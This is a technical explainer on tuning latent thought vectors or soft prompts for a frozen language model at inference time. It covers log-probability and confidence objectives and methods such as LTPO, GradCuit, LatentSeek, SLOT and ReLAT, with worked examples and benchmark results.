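# Tuning latent thought vectors at inference time to raise a frozen model's own token log-probability

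## How a language model scores text and what it means to freeze it

Latent thought vectors are lists of numbers that a program adds to a language model's computation for a single question. The program adjusts them until the model assigns higher probability to its own output, then leaves them in place while the model answers. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, do not change. The same approach works on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The simplest version raises the average log-probability of the words the model produces. Many published methods instead raise some other measure of the model's confidence, and many find the direction of adjustment by random trial rather than computing it exactly with calculus.

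### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, to represent each token. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), these vectors contain 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and 4,096 in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Researchers have used both of these open models to test latent thought vectors.

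The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 28 in that Qwen model and 32 in the Llama, and each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. Inside a layer, self-attention builds each position's new vector by mixing in information from the positions before it, in proportions that depend on how well their vectors match. A mask hides later positions, so anything inserted into the sequence can affect only what comes after it.

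After the last layer, a function called softmax turns the final hidden state into the next-token distribution, which gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, after the words "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your".

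To produce text, the program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time. Greedy decoding gives the same output whenever the input is the same, so if the answer changes after tuning, the change comes from the vectors and not from random sampling. It does not guarantee the most probable text overall, because the most probable next token can lead to improbable continuations.

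### Log-probability and its average

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the prompt and everything written so far. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

Long products of numbers below 1 shrink towards zero very quickly, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average token log-probability:

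$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

A token with probability 1 contributes zero and any other token contributes a negative number, so higher means closer to zero.

Suppose a change to the input raises the probabilities of an answer's three tokens from 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 |
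| Probability of the whole answer | 0.360 | 0.599 |
| Natural logarithms | −0.693, −0.223, −0.105 | −0.357, −0.105, −0.051 |
| Average token log-probability | −0.341 | −0.171 |

Undoing the logarithm converts the averages to a typical token probability of 0.71 before tuning and 0.84 after. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the first token, where the model was least certain and the probability had the most room to rise.

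The average matters because the sum of log-probabilities falls as an answer gets longer. An answer ten times as long, with the same mix of probabilities, would have a total probability of about 0.00004 but the same average of −0.341. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a wrong answer can score −0.171 as easily as a right one.

### Freezing the weights and tuning the input

The score depends on two sets of numbers, the weights $\theta$ and the input vectors $e$, so it is natural to write it as $S(\theta, e)$. A gradient lists, for each number in a chosen set, how fast the score rises as that number rises. Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and nudges them. A program can just as well take it with respect to the input vectors and nudge those:

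$$e \leftarrow e + \eta \, \nabla_e S(\theta, e),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Backpropagation computes this gradient exactly, by working back from the score through every layer to the input. The derivatives pass through the weights on the way, but nothing requires the program to alter them. A frozen model is one whose weights stay put for the whole procedure, and freezing them still leaves the input free to move.

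This works for vectors but not for tokens, because no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A vector can sit anywhere between their embeddings, or far from the embedding of every word in the vocabulary.

Adding vectors to the input also differs from adding parts to the network. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) contrasts input vectors with adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. Adapters change the function that the network computes, whereas input vectors change only the input to that function, as a written prompt does, so removing them leaves the original model unchanged.

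### Earlier ways of steering a frozen model

The most familiar way to improve a frozen model's answers is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, sometimes just by telling it to reason step by step. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) describes two stages: the model generates reasoning text from the question, then generates the answer from the question and that text, so the written steps act as extra input. These steps can raise accuracy considerably on complex problems, but the model must generate them one token at a time, and much of the text can be padding. Latent thought vectors also give the model extra input before it answers, but not as text.

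Written prompts limit the input to embeddings of real words. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) removed that limit by placing a short sequence of trainable vectors before the input at every layer of the model. Li and Liang trained the vectors by backpropagation to maximise the log-probability of the correct output across a labelled training set. For a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights, the prefix contained about 250,000 numbers. It did slightly better than retraining the whole model at describing restaurants from tables of data, scoring 69.7 against 68.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written reference texts. It did somewhat worse at summarising news articles.

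When Li and Liang tuned only the input embeddings and let the frozen layers compute the rest, BLEU dropped to 62.2 at best. Moving the vectors from before the input to between the input and the output lowered BLEU by only two or three points. They attribute this smaller drop to the fact that vectors placed after the input cannot influence how the model represents it, which follows from the masking in self-attention.

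Lester and colleagues showed that tuning the input embeddings could be enough after all. They placed a set of vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input, trained it on labelled examples of one task and reused it for every input of that task. For the largest T5 model, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors holds 20,480 numbers. They too used backpropagation to raise the log-probability of correct answers, for 30,000 steps per task. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts did worse than full retraining on small models and matched it at 11 billion weights. Model size may well explain why this result differs from Li and Liang's, since their GPT-2 was some thirty times smaller, although the tasks differed too.

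T5 was originally trained to fill in blanks, and every output it learned to produce began with a special marker. With that version frozen, soft prompts worked well at only two of the five model sizes. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer and scored zero. Further training on ordinary next-token prediction before freezing made soft prompts reliable at every size. So, at least in smaller models, input vectors may not overcome a strong tendency in the frozen weights.

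The tuned vectors were hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each vector and often found tight clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole did not form an intelligible instruction.

Unlike latent thought vectors, soft prompts and prefixes learn from a labelled dataset, often thousands of examples, so a good score does not show that the frozen model could already do the task. They also serve a whole task rather than a single question. Li and Liang mention a closer precedent from 2020, in which Subramani and colleagues tuned a separate vector for each sentence until a pretrained language model reproduced that sentence. This required the target sentence, and at inference time the right answer is not available.

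#### Vectors computed from images

The vectors can also come from something other than text. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) took a 7-billion-weight language model trained only on text and trained a separate image network to convert each picture into two vectors the width of a token embedding. They used about three million captioned images and maximised the log-probability of each caption. Backpropagation ran through the frozen language model and the image vectors into the image network, but only the image network's weights changed.

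The combined system answered 29.5% of questions about images correctly on a standard test, without any training on question answering. When the team also trained the language model's weights, accuracy fell to 24.0%, which is some evidence that freezing preserves abilities that training on a narrower dataset would weaken. In a control run with the images blacked out, the system still scored 26.2%, so most of the 29.5% came from the language model's guesses about likely answers and only about three points came from seeing the image.

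#### Tuning on one unlabelled image

None of these methods tunes anything while answering a question. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this for image classification with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The method replaces the fixed wording "a photo of a" with vectors and tunes them afresh for each test image, without a label.

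Without a label there is no correct answer whose log-probability the program could raise, so they used a confidence score, negative entropy. For class probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_K$ the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one class dominates. With two classes, an even split gives 0.693 and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.325. The method makes many randomly altered copies of the image and discards those on which CLIP is least confident (a crop may have cut out the object). It then averages the class probabilities over the remaining copies and uses gradients to tune the prompt vectors so that the entropy of that average falls. This entropy is low only when CLIP is confident on each copy and its predictions agree across copies. On test sets whose images differ in style or difficulty from the usual ones, accuracy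 was on average 3.6 percentage points higher than with the hand-written prompt.

Some of that gain may come from using altered copies of the image rather than from tuning the vectors. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) describes a method that also uses altered copies but tunes no prompt and works only on CLIP's final embeddings. This method was more accurate than test-time prompt tuning and significantly faster. Entropy is also a flawed score, because it falls just as far when the model becomes sure of the wrong class. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies overconfident errors as a cause of poor results when the tuning relies on unlabelled test data alone.

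### The procedure in five steps

Tuning latent thought vectors applies this per-input tuning to models that generate answers. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) does this with a method called Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO). LTPO uses a confidence score and a policy gradient, whereas the simplest version would use the average token log-probability and backpropagation.

1. **Add vectors.** Insert a few vectors into the model's computation for the question. LTPO appends them to the question and starts them off as the embeddings of a placeholder token.
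2. **Run the model** on the question and the vectors together, with its weights frozen.
3. **Score its output.** LTPO computes its confidence score from the next-token distributions at the positions of the vectors, so the model does not have to write any text at this stage.
4. **Adjust the vectors** to raise the score. LTPO shifts them by random noise, measures the score of the shifted version, and moves them along the noise by an amount that grows with that score. Then go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.
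5. **Answer.** Leave the tuned vectors in place and let the model generate its reply, which Ye and colleagues do by greedy decoding. The next question starts again at step 1 with fresh vectors.

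## What a latent thought vector is and where it enters the model

The first step of the procedure adds vectors to the computation but does not specify their initial values or where in the model they go. Their location determines which later tokens they can influence and by what route.

### The definition

For a model whose hidden states contain $d$ numbers each, the object is a set of $K$ vectors of the same width,

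$$H = (h_1, \ldots, h_K), \qquad h_k \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

The vectors last for only one question. Ye and colleagues used eight of them with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on competition mathematics. In that model $d$ is 4,096, so the eight vectors contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 adjustable numbers, while a written prompt of the same length allows only eight choices from the vocabulary. Across all their models and tasks, they used between 2 and 10 vectors.

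A latent thought vector has width $d$, the same as the hidden states that every layer of a language model produces. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes the two by reuse. An ordinary hidden state is used only within a single pass through the model, whereas a latent thought becomes an input to a later computation, alongside the question. If the latent thought misrepresents part of the question, the error can carry through to the answer, and inspecting the vector alone does not reveal it.

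### After the prompt, at the input embeddings

LTPO, the method of Ye and colleagues, places the vectors after the embeddings of the prompt $x$. The probability of an output $y$ of $n$ tokens becomes

$$P(y \mid x, H) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, H, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

$H$ appears in every factor because every answer token can attend to the vectors' positions at every layer. The vectors also pass through every layer, so the hidden states at their positions take in information from the question. The attention mask prevents the question tokens from attending to the vectors.

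LTPO's prompt supplies the placeholder tokens from which the vectors start. It also says that these tokens "contain compressed latent reasoning information" and that the model can ignore them if they don't help. The method therefore adds instructions as well as vectors. Ye and colleagues' untuned-placeholder control keeps the same wording, which makes it a fairer comparison than a plain prompt.

*Reasoning Within the Mind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this insertion site in models that take images. Its method, DMLR, adds four vectors to the embeddings of the text and the image. Like LTPO, DMLR maximises a confidence score using a policy gradient. During tuning, it also selects the image patches that most improve this score and inserts them next to the vectors, so the patches may account for part of any gain.

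### Between prompt and answer, at a middle layer

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, insert the vectors partway up the stack. The first $\ell$ layers process the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The vectors $Z$ then go between the two sets of hidden states,

$$[\,h_x^{(\ell)},\; Z,\; h_{y_{<i}}^{(\ell)}\,],$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $i$. The remaining layers process this longer sequence. The factorisation has the same form as LTPO's:

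$$P(y \mid x, Z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, Z, y_{<i}).$$

Every later token can again attend to the vectors, but only in the upper layers. The main experiments use the halfway point, layer 16 of 32 in the Llama model above.

GradCuit adds the stock sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" to the prompt. It runs the sentence through the lower layers and adds a tunable offset to the resulting hidden states, so there is one vector for each token in the sentence. The offset starts at zero, so until the first update the model processes the sentence exactly as it would ordinary text.

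GradCuit lowers the token log-probabilities of rejected answers instead of raising those of good ones. The model first writes an answer and then, under a separate prompt, outputs a verdict on whether that answer is correct. The search ends if the verdict is positive. Otherwise, GradCuit backpropagates through the upper layers to move the offset so that the rejected answer becomes less probable, and the model tries again. This is a policy gradient with the verdict as the reward and the derivatives computed by backpropagation.

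Yu and colleagues also tested placing the vectors at different depths in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, accuracy was 30.3% with the vectors a quarter of the way or halfway up the model and 29.8% with them at the input embeddings, a difference of one question. The middle layers had their largest advantage on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and moving the vectors three quarters of the way up brought no further gain. They argue that hidden states in the middle already reflect the context and still have enough layers above them to influence the answer. These results come from one small model, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about depth.

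### At the final hidden states

*Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a method called LatentSeek. The model first writes an ordinary chain-of-thought answer. LatentSeek then tunes the final hidden states, just before softmax, for the opening part of that answer, such as the first 20%. The number of vectors therefore grows with the length of the answer. At 20%, a 300-token answer would give 60 vectors, or about 246,000 numbers in the Llama model with 8 billion weights.

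Each tuned vector $z_t$ then produces one token, and the model continues from those tokens as usual:

$$P(y \mid x, Z) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} P(y_t \mid z_t) \prod_{t=K+1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The second product does not contain $Z$, so a vector can affect the text after the first $K$ tokens only through the token it decodes to.

Li and colleagues use greedy decoding, which tightens the restriction further. In the earlier example, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If tuning moves these to 0.39 and 0.38, the output is still "all" and nothing after it changes. A slightly larger shift changes the output to "the" and may change everything that follows. At the other two sites, even the smaller shift could slightly change the probabilities of every later token.

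In the first product, each opening token depends only on its own vector and not on the words before it, so neighbouring words may not fit together. One LatentSeek answer includes the phrase "down step two andLet" and still reaches the correct result. Li and colleagues chose this independence because, they argue, the search would otherwise concentrate on the first vector.

LatentSeek in effect uses continuous vectors to search over written openings. Its reward is a score that the model gives its own answer, and its policy gradient reaches each vector only through the probability of that vector's token. When LatentSeek corrects an answer, this shows that the frozen model can solve the problem after a different opening, perhaps a garbled one. The correction is not evidence that a vector with no equivalent in words can help the model reason.

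### Similar objects

Several techniques besides soft prompts also give a model continuous vectors, and the names overlap.

In systems that use continuous thoughts, training teaches a model to produce vectors for its own later use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the process as a loop, in which the model computes a hidden state $h_k$ from the prompt and the vectors so far, and a function $g$ turns it into the next input vector:

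$$e_{k+1} = g(h_k).$$

After $K$ rounds, the model writes its answer with the same factorisation as in LTPO, but here a forward pass computes the vectors and nothing searches for better ones. Coconut, the best-known example, gradually replaces written reasoning steps with such vectors during training. In SoftCoT, as Ye and colleagues describe it, a small assistant model produces the vectors and a trained module converts them for the main model. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) trains a model to use such vectors only where it gave the next token a low probability. As with soft prompts, the success of any of these methods may reflect what the training added.

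Soft tokens require no training. At each reasoning step, the program skips the choice of a single word and feeds back an average of the word embeddings, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$e = \sum_{v} p_v\, e_v.$$

Such an average always lies among the existing embeddings, whereas a latent thought vector can take any value. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined close to a million of these steps in QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The model's prediction after a soft token was nearly identical to its prediction after the token's most probable word alone. Even when the weights of two words were set by hand to 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both appeared in the first few layers, but the heavier one then dominated. If tuned vectors behave similarly, a vector between two words would act much like one of them, and any effect that ordinary text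 can't produce would have to come from vectors farther from the existing embeddings.

A program adds a steering vector to existing hidden states, so the vector does not take up a position in the sequence. Its direction is usually computed beforehand and reused across inputs. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that steering a small number of internal features can improve reasoning without chain-of-thought prompting and, in larger models, nearly match the gains from that prompting. GradCuit's offset resembles a steering vector in form, but the program tunes it afresh for each question and applies it only at the positions of the stock sentence. An older method, PPLM, also adjusts a frozen model's activations by gradient during inference, but it takes the gradient from a separate model that scores an attribute of the text, such as its topic.

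Latent-Thought Language Models share the name and much of the procedure. In *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a language model together with a set of vectors for each text. Each layer has its own vectors and reads them through cross-attention, separately from the token sequence. Training alternates about 16 quick gradient steps on the vectors with one slow step on the weights. To continue a new text, the method keeps the weights fixed and tunes vectors to make the given text more probable, with a penalty for straying from a standard normal distribution. This last stage is very close to tuning vectors for an ordinary frozen model, except that these weights were trained to work with such vectors.

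### Vectors unlike anything in training

An ordinary language model has had no such preparation. During its training on text, the first layer received only word embeddings, and each later layer received only what the earlier layers computed from them. A tuned vector can be far from all of these inputs, so the model may not process it sensibly.

A vector can be out of range because of its length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Su, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, measured norms in a product recommender built on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Final hidden states averaged about 45 and input embeddings about 3, which they reported as a roughly 14-fold difference. Copying a final hidden state into the input, as Coconut does, therefore supplies a vector many times longer than a typical word embedding.

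A vector's length matters because Llama and Qwen models rescale the vector before a layer processes it, but add the layer's result to the original, unscaled vector. These additions barely change a vector that is far too long, so it picks up little information from its context. If the vector is too short, the additions soon outweigh it.

Rescaling corrects the length but not the direction. Su and colleagues instead replaced each hidden state with a weighted average of 64 learned vectors that started as word embeddings. When they fed back raw hidden states, training broke down within the first pass through the data. They attributed this to combining raw states with their training objective, which scored every intermediate step. Coconut, by contrast, trains successfully on raw states. *SkillMem* (2026) describes a remedy from LatentMAS, a matrix calculated from the model's input and output embeddings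 that converts final hidden states into approximate input embeddings. Some mismatch remains.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) separates the effect of a latent vector's length from that of its direction, in a model trained to take latent steps. The model got every answer right with its own latent state but only a third of them (33.3%) when zeros took that state's place. A random vector of equal length cost just 9.5 percentage points, less than the 19 points lost by skipping the step altogether. In that model, then, the vector's length mattered much more than its direction. A frozen model that never trained on latent steps could behave differently, but the result is a good reason to compare tuned vectors with random ones of equal length.

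Starting values help keep vectors in range. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), on another recommender, notes that randomly initialised latent embeddings carry no meaning and fall outside the distribution of the pretrained ones. The model is given a warm-up stage of training to fix this. That stage isn't available with frozen weights and a single question, which is a practical reason to start from real embeddings or hidden states.

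How far the vectors then move differs widely between methods. GradCuit doesn't limit their norm, but it makes at most ten updates, each changing a number by about 0.001, so a vector of 4,096 numbers can move roughly 0.6. LTPO's trial vectors move much further. By default, its noise starts with a standard deviation of 5 in every number. For a vector of the same width, this gives a noise vector of length 5 × √4,096 = 320, about a hundred times the norm of a word embedding in Su and colleagues' model. The update is far smaller than the noise, so LTPO measures the model's confidence far from where the vectors will move next. DMLR sets its noise at 10%.

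Liu and colleagues plotted DMLR's tuned vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE and found a tight cluster, separate from both the text and the image embeddings. They interpret the cluster as a shared representation that belongs to neither text nor images. Vectors that had drifted out of the normal input range could produce the same plot, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between clusters. LatentSeek avoids out-of-range inputs because its vectors become ordinary tokens before any layer processes them.

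## Average token log-probability and the scores used in its place

Once a program adds vectors $H$ to a question $x$, the average token log-probability becomes a function of those vectors:

$$J(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, H, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

The text $y$ in the formula can be an answer that someone supplies, the question itself, or whatever the model has just written, and each choice gives a different procedure. Several methods drop $J$ and instead maximise a score that takes less compute or that may track correctness better.

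### What averaging does

For a fixed text, the length $n$ is constant, so the vectors that maximise the sum of the log-probabilities also maximise their average. For this reason, the several methods below that use a sum are still closely related to $J$.

Length starts to matter when the text can change during tuning. Suppose the model answers in two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, which gives an average of −0.69. Suppose the tuned vectors then lead it to add 18 tokens of predictable filler, each with a probability of 0.99:

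$$\frac{2 \log 0.5 + 18 \log 0.99}{20} = \frac{-1.386 - 0.181}{20} \approx -0.08.$$

The average is much higher, even though the model assigns the same probabilities as before to the two tokens that carry the answer. Length also affects the sum, but in the opposite direction: it falls from −1.39 to −1.57, so maximising it would favour the short answer.

One remedy is to give surprising tokens more weight. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) trains a separate text generator and can concentrate the training on tokens with high surprisal, $-\log p$, under a frozen model. In the example above, weights proportional to surprisal would give the two uncertain tokens 88% of the total weight.

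### Text that someone supplies

Soft prompts and prefixes are trained to maximise the log-probability of correct answers from a labelled dataset. *Personality Latents* (2026) applies the same objective to one person's writing. A trained encoder predicts a vector from the writing, and a trained adapter converts that vector into input for a frozen language model. A few dozen gradient steps then adjust the vector to make the writing more probable, with a penalty that stops its norm growing too large. The system stores the adjusted vector and reuses it whenever it generates text for that person.

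*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tunes a soft prompt of 128 vectors, placed where the system prompt would go, to raise the log-probability of the responses in a dataset. It then prompts the frozen model to describe the soft prompt in words. Both methods need the target text in advance, so neither objective can be used to find the answer to a new question.

### The question as the text

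The question is always available, and making it more probable requires no label. *SLOT* (2025) tunes a single vector $\delta$, which it adds to the final hidden state at every position, to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i, \delta),$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The vector starts at zero and typically takes three steps by backpropagation. Because it enters after the last layer, the program can run the frozen model once, store the final hidden states and repeat only the last multiplication. The vector then stays in place while the model answers.

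Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 57.5% to 66.2%. The older Qwen-7B gained 3.0 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Its C-Eval scores rose in science subjects and fell slightly in the humanities.

These gains may have little to do with the individual question. The same $\delta$ applies at every position, so it shifts the score of each vocabulary entry by a fixed amount throughout the answer. On GSM8K the shift favoured words such as "think" and "reasoning" and suppressed the end-of-text token most, which would lengthen the answer to any question. Compliance with the required answer format also improved during tuning, which may explain some of the extra correct answers. A simple way to check whether the gains depend on the question would be to reuse a vector tuned on a different one.

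### Test-time reconstruction

*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* also maximises the log-probability of the question, but routes it through a set of latent thoughts. The reasoning behind its method, ReLAT, is that if the latent thoughts have kept the details of a question, the model should be able to reproduce the question from them. Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the question and produces 16 vectors, one after another. Each is a soft token, a weighted average of word embeddings.
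2. The model receives these vectors $E$ without the question in front of them. The program adds up the log-probabilities of the question's tokens, $\sum_k \log p(x_k \mid E, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$, leaving out formatting tokens.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the vectors to a set of small adapters, and the program updates those adapters.

Because of the attention mask, the vectors have to come before the question here.

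The adapters are LoRA adapters, which add the product of two narrow matrices to an existing weight matrix, so a layer that used $W_0$ now uses $W_0 + BA$. The original weights stay fixed, and the program resets the adapters after every question, but the model isn't frozen because it answers with altered weights. The program changes the vectors only indirectly, by tuning the adapters. After 16 rounds, the adapted model answers from the original question alone, without the vectors. ReLAT therefore tests the reconstruction objective, but not the practice of leaving tuned vectors in place.

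With ReLAT, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose for all four models in the study. Qwen3-8B went from 50.9% to 67.1%, and its largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. It solved 73.3% of them with ReLAT, 50.0% without it and 56.7% with LatentMAS, which passes latent states forward without checking them against the question. ReLAT's lead over LatentMAS is five problems, and it depends on the learning rate. The 73.3% came from the best of four learning rates tested on the same problems, and the other three gave 63.3%, 60.0% and 53.3%.

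A control called direct reconstruction helps isolate what the latent thoughts contribute. It updates the same kind of adapters for the same number of steps, but raises the log-probability of each question token given only the question tokens before it. SLOT uses the same objective but updates a single vector instead of adapters.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | MedQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
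| Qwen3-4B, no tuning | 43.3 | 47.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct reconstruction | 43.3 | 56.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReLAT | 56.7 | 67.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no tuning | 46.7 | 53.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct reconstruction | 50.0 | 67.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLAT | 63.3 | 74.0 | 48.0 |

Direct reconstruction accounts for a good part of the gain on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It does little on the other two tests and makes the smaller model worse at GPQA-Diamond. So making the question more probable doesn't fully explain ReLAT's results, and sending the gradient through the latent thoughts seems to matter. It's less clear why, because the model never reads those thoughts when it answers.

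The choice of objective made less difference on some tasks. COME, a method that reduces entropy, brought Qwen3-8B to 75.0% on the programming test MBPP+ and 45.5% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 76.7% and 48.0% for ReLAT. On AIME 2025, COME scored 53.3%, solving three fewer problems than ReLAT. ReLAT was also slower, taking 1,168 seconds per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 434 for ordinary inference and 837 for direct reconstruction.

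### The model's own output

The other text available at inference is the answer the model has just written. In the simplest version of the procedure, the program generates an answer, tunes the vectors to make that answer more probable, and generates again.

With greedy decoding, tuning can easily leave the answer unchanged. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable one, so if tuning lifts every token of an answer above 0.5, the model will write the same answer again, whether or not it is right. The three-token example in the first section ends with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, so the model would repeat that answer.

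Sampling brings a different difficulty. Suppose the program draws an answer at random and takes one step to raise its total log-probability, treating the text as fixed. Averaged over all the answers it might have drawn, these steps cancel out, because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1. To make progress, the program has to take into account that the vectors also change which texts are likely to appear. The quantity it then maximises is

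$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log p(y)] = -H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ here stands for the entropy of the model's output distribution. Apart from the division by length, making sampled text more probable on average is the same thing as reducing entropy. This is the main reason why negative entropy is a natural substitute for $J$.

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to the plain objective in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*. The method builds on their earlier Latent-Thought Language Models and keeps the weights fixed. It first fits the vectors to the question, then runs 30 rounds. In each round, the model writes a solution using the current vectors, and backpropagation then adjusts the vectors for 16 steps to raise the total log-probability of the question and that solution together, with the same kind of penalty as in the earlier models. After the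 last round, the program returns the solution with the highest likelihood.

Going from one round to 30 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 25.9% to 31.5%. Accuracy also rose on two other sets of arithmetic problems, from 47.4% to 51.5% on SVAMP and from 63.0% to 68.0% on MultiArith. Some of the gain may come from having 30 solutions to choose from rather than from tuning, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. If the program ranks solutions by total likelihood, it also favours short ones.

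Kong and colleagues trained the model from scratch to use such vectors, and it has only 0.2 billion weights. Its decoder attends only to the previous 64 tokens, so information from further back has to pass through the vectors. They say likelihood is a useful guide because the training data contains near-expert solutions. An ordinary frozen language model has neither been trained to use such vectors nor had the benefit of such data, so the result is only weak evidence that maximising $J$ over its own output would help it.

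### Grading the finished answer

To avoid reinforcing whatever the frozen model happens to write, LatentSeek uses the same model to grade each complete answer. It prompts the model separately to check the mathematics and converts the reply into a reward between −1 and 0. For some models, Li and colleagues add a reward for following the required format. The answer's token probabilities are used only in the policy gradient, not to calculate the reward.

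Since the reward is never positive, updates are designed only to lower the log-probability of the current opening or leave it unchanged. GradCuit works in the same direction, with a reward of 0 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected or unreadable one. Its verifier receives the question and the final answer but not the reasoning. Yu and colleagues multiply this reward by the sum of the answer's token log-probabilities, without dividing by length. The plain objective would instead raise the log-probability of whatever the model has written, so an increase in accuracy under either method is not evidence that maximising $J$ works.

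*LatentWeave* (2026), which works on models that take images as input, also scores the generated output. It keeps the weights fixed and tunes hidden states to maximise a task-specific reward instead of a log-probability.

### Confidence at the vectors' positions

Grading an answer is slow because it requires generating one in every round. LTPO and DMLR avoid this by scoring the next-token distributions at the vectors' positions. Both estimate the policy gradient by adding random noise to the vectors.

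For the distribution $p_j$ at the $j$-th vector, Ye and colleagues define LTPO's confidence as the negative mean log-probability of the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$C_j = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \mathrm{top}_k} \log p_j(v).$$

The reward is the mean of $C_j$ over all the vectors, and Ye and colleagues interpret a higher value as greater certainty.

DMLR uses truncated entropy, which is the usual entropy formula restricted to the $k$ most probable tokens. Liu and colleagues subtract its mean over the $K$ vectors from 1:

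$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \Big(-\sum_{v \in \mathrm{top}_k} p_j(v) \log p_j(v)\Big).$$

Both scores measure how certain the model is about the next token at each vector's position, not how confident it is in the answer. Most vectors are followed by another vector, which need not correspond to any word. The last vector's distribution predicts, at most, the first token of the reply. Both methods assume that greater certainty at these positions leads to better reasoning afterwards.

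### Testing the printed formulas

A confidence score should at least be higher for a confident distribution than for an uncertain one. The table shows the scores from both formulas for four distributions, with $k = 10$ and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's. The columns marked "rescaled" show the scores after dividing the top ten probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1.

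| Next-token distribution | LTPO | LTPO, rescaled | DMLR | DMLR, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all 128,000 tokens | 11.76 | 2.30 | 0.999 | −1.30 |
| 0.1 on each of ten tokens | 2.30 | 2.30 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 0.99 on one token, 0.001 on each of nine others | 6.22 | 6.22 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.9999 on one token, the rest shared evenly | 18.87 | 18.87 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

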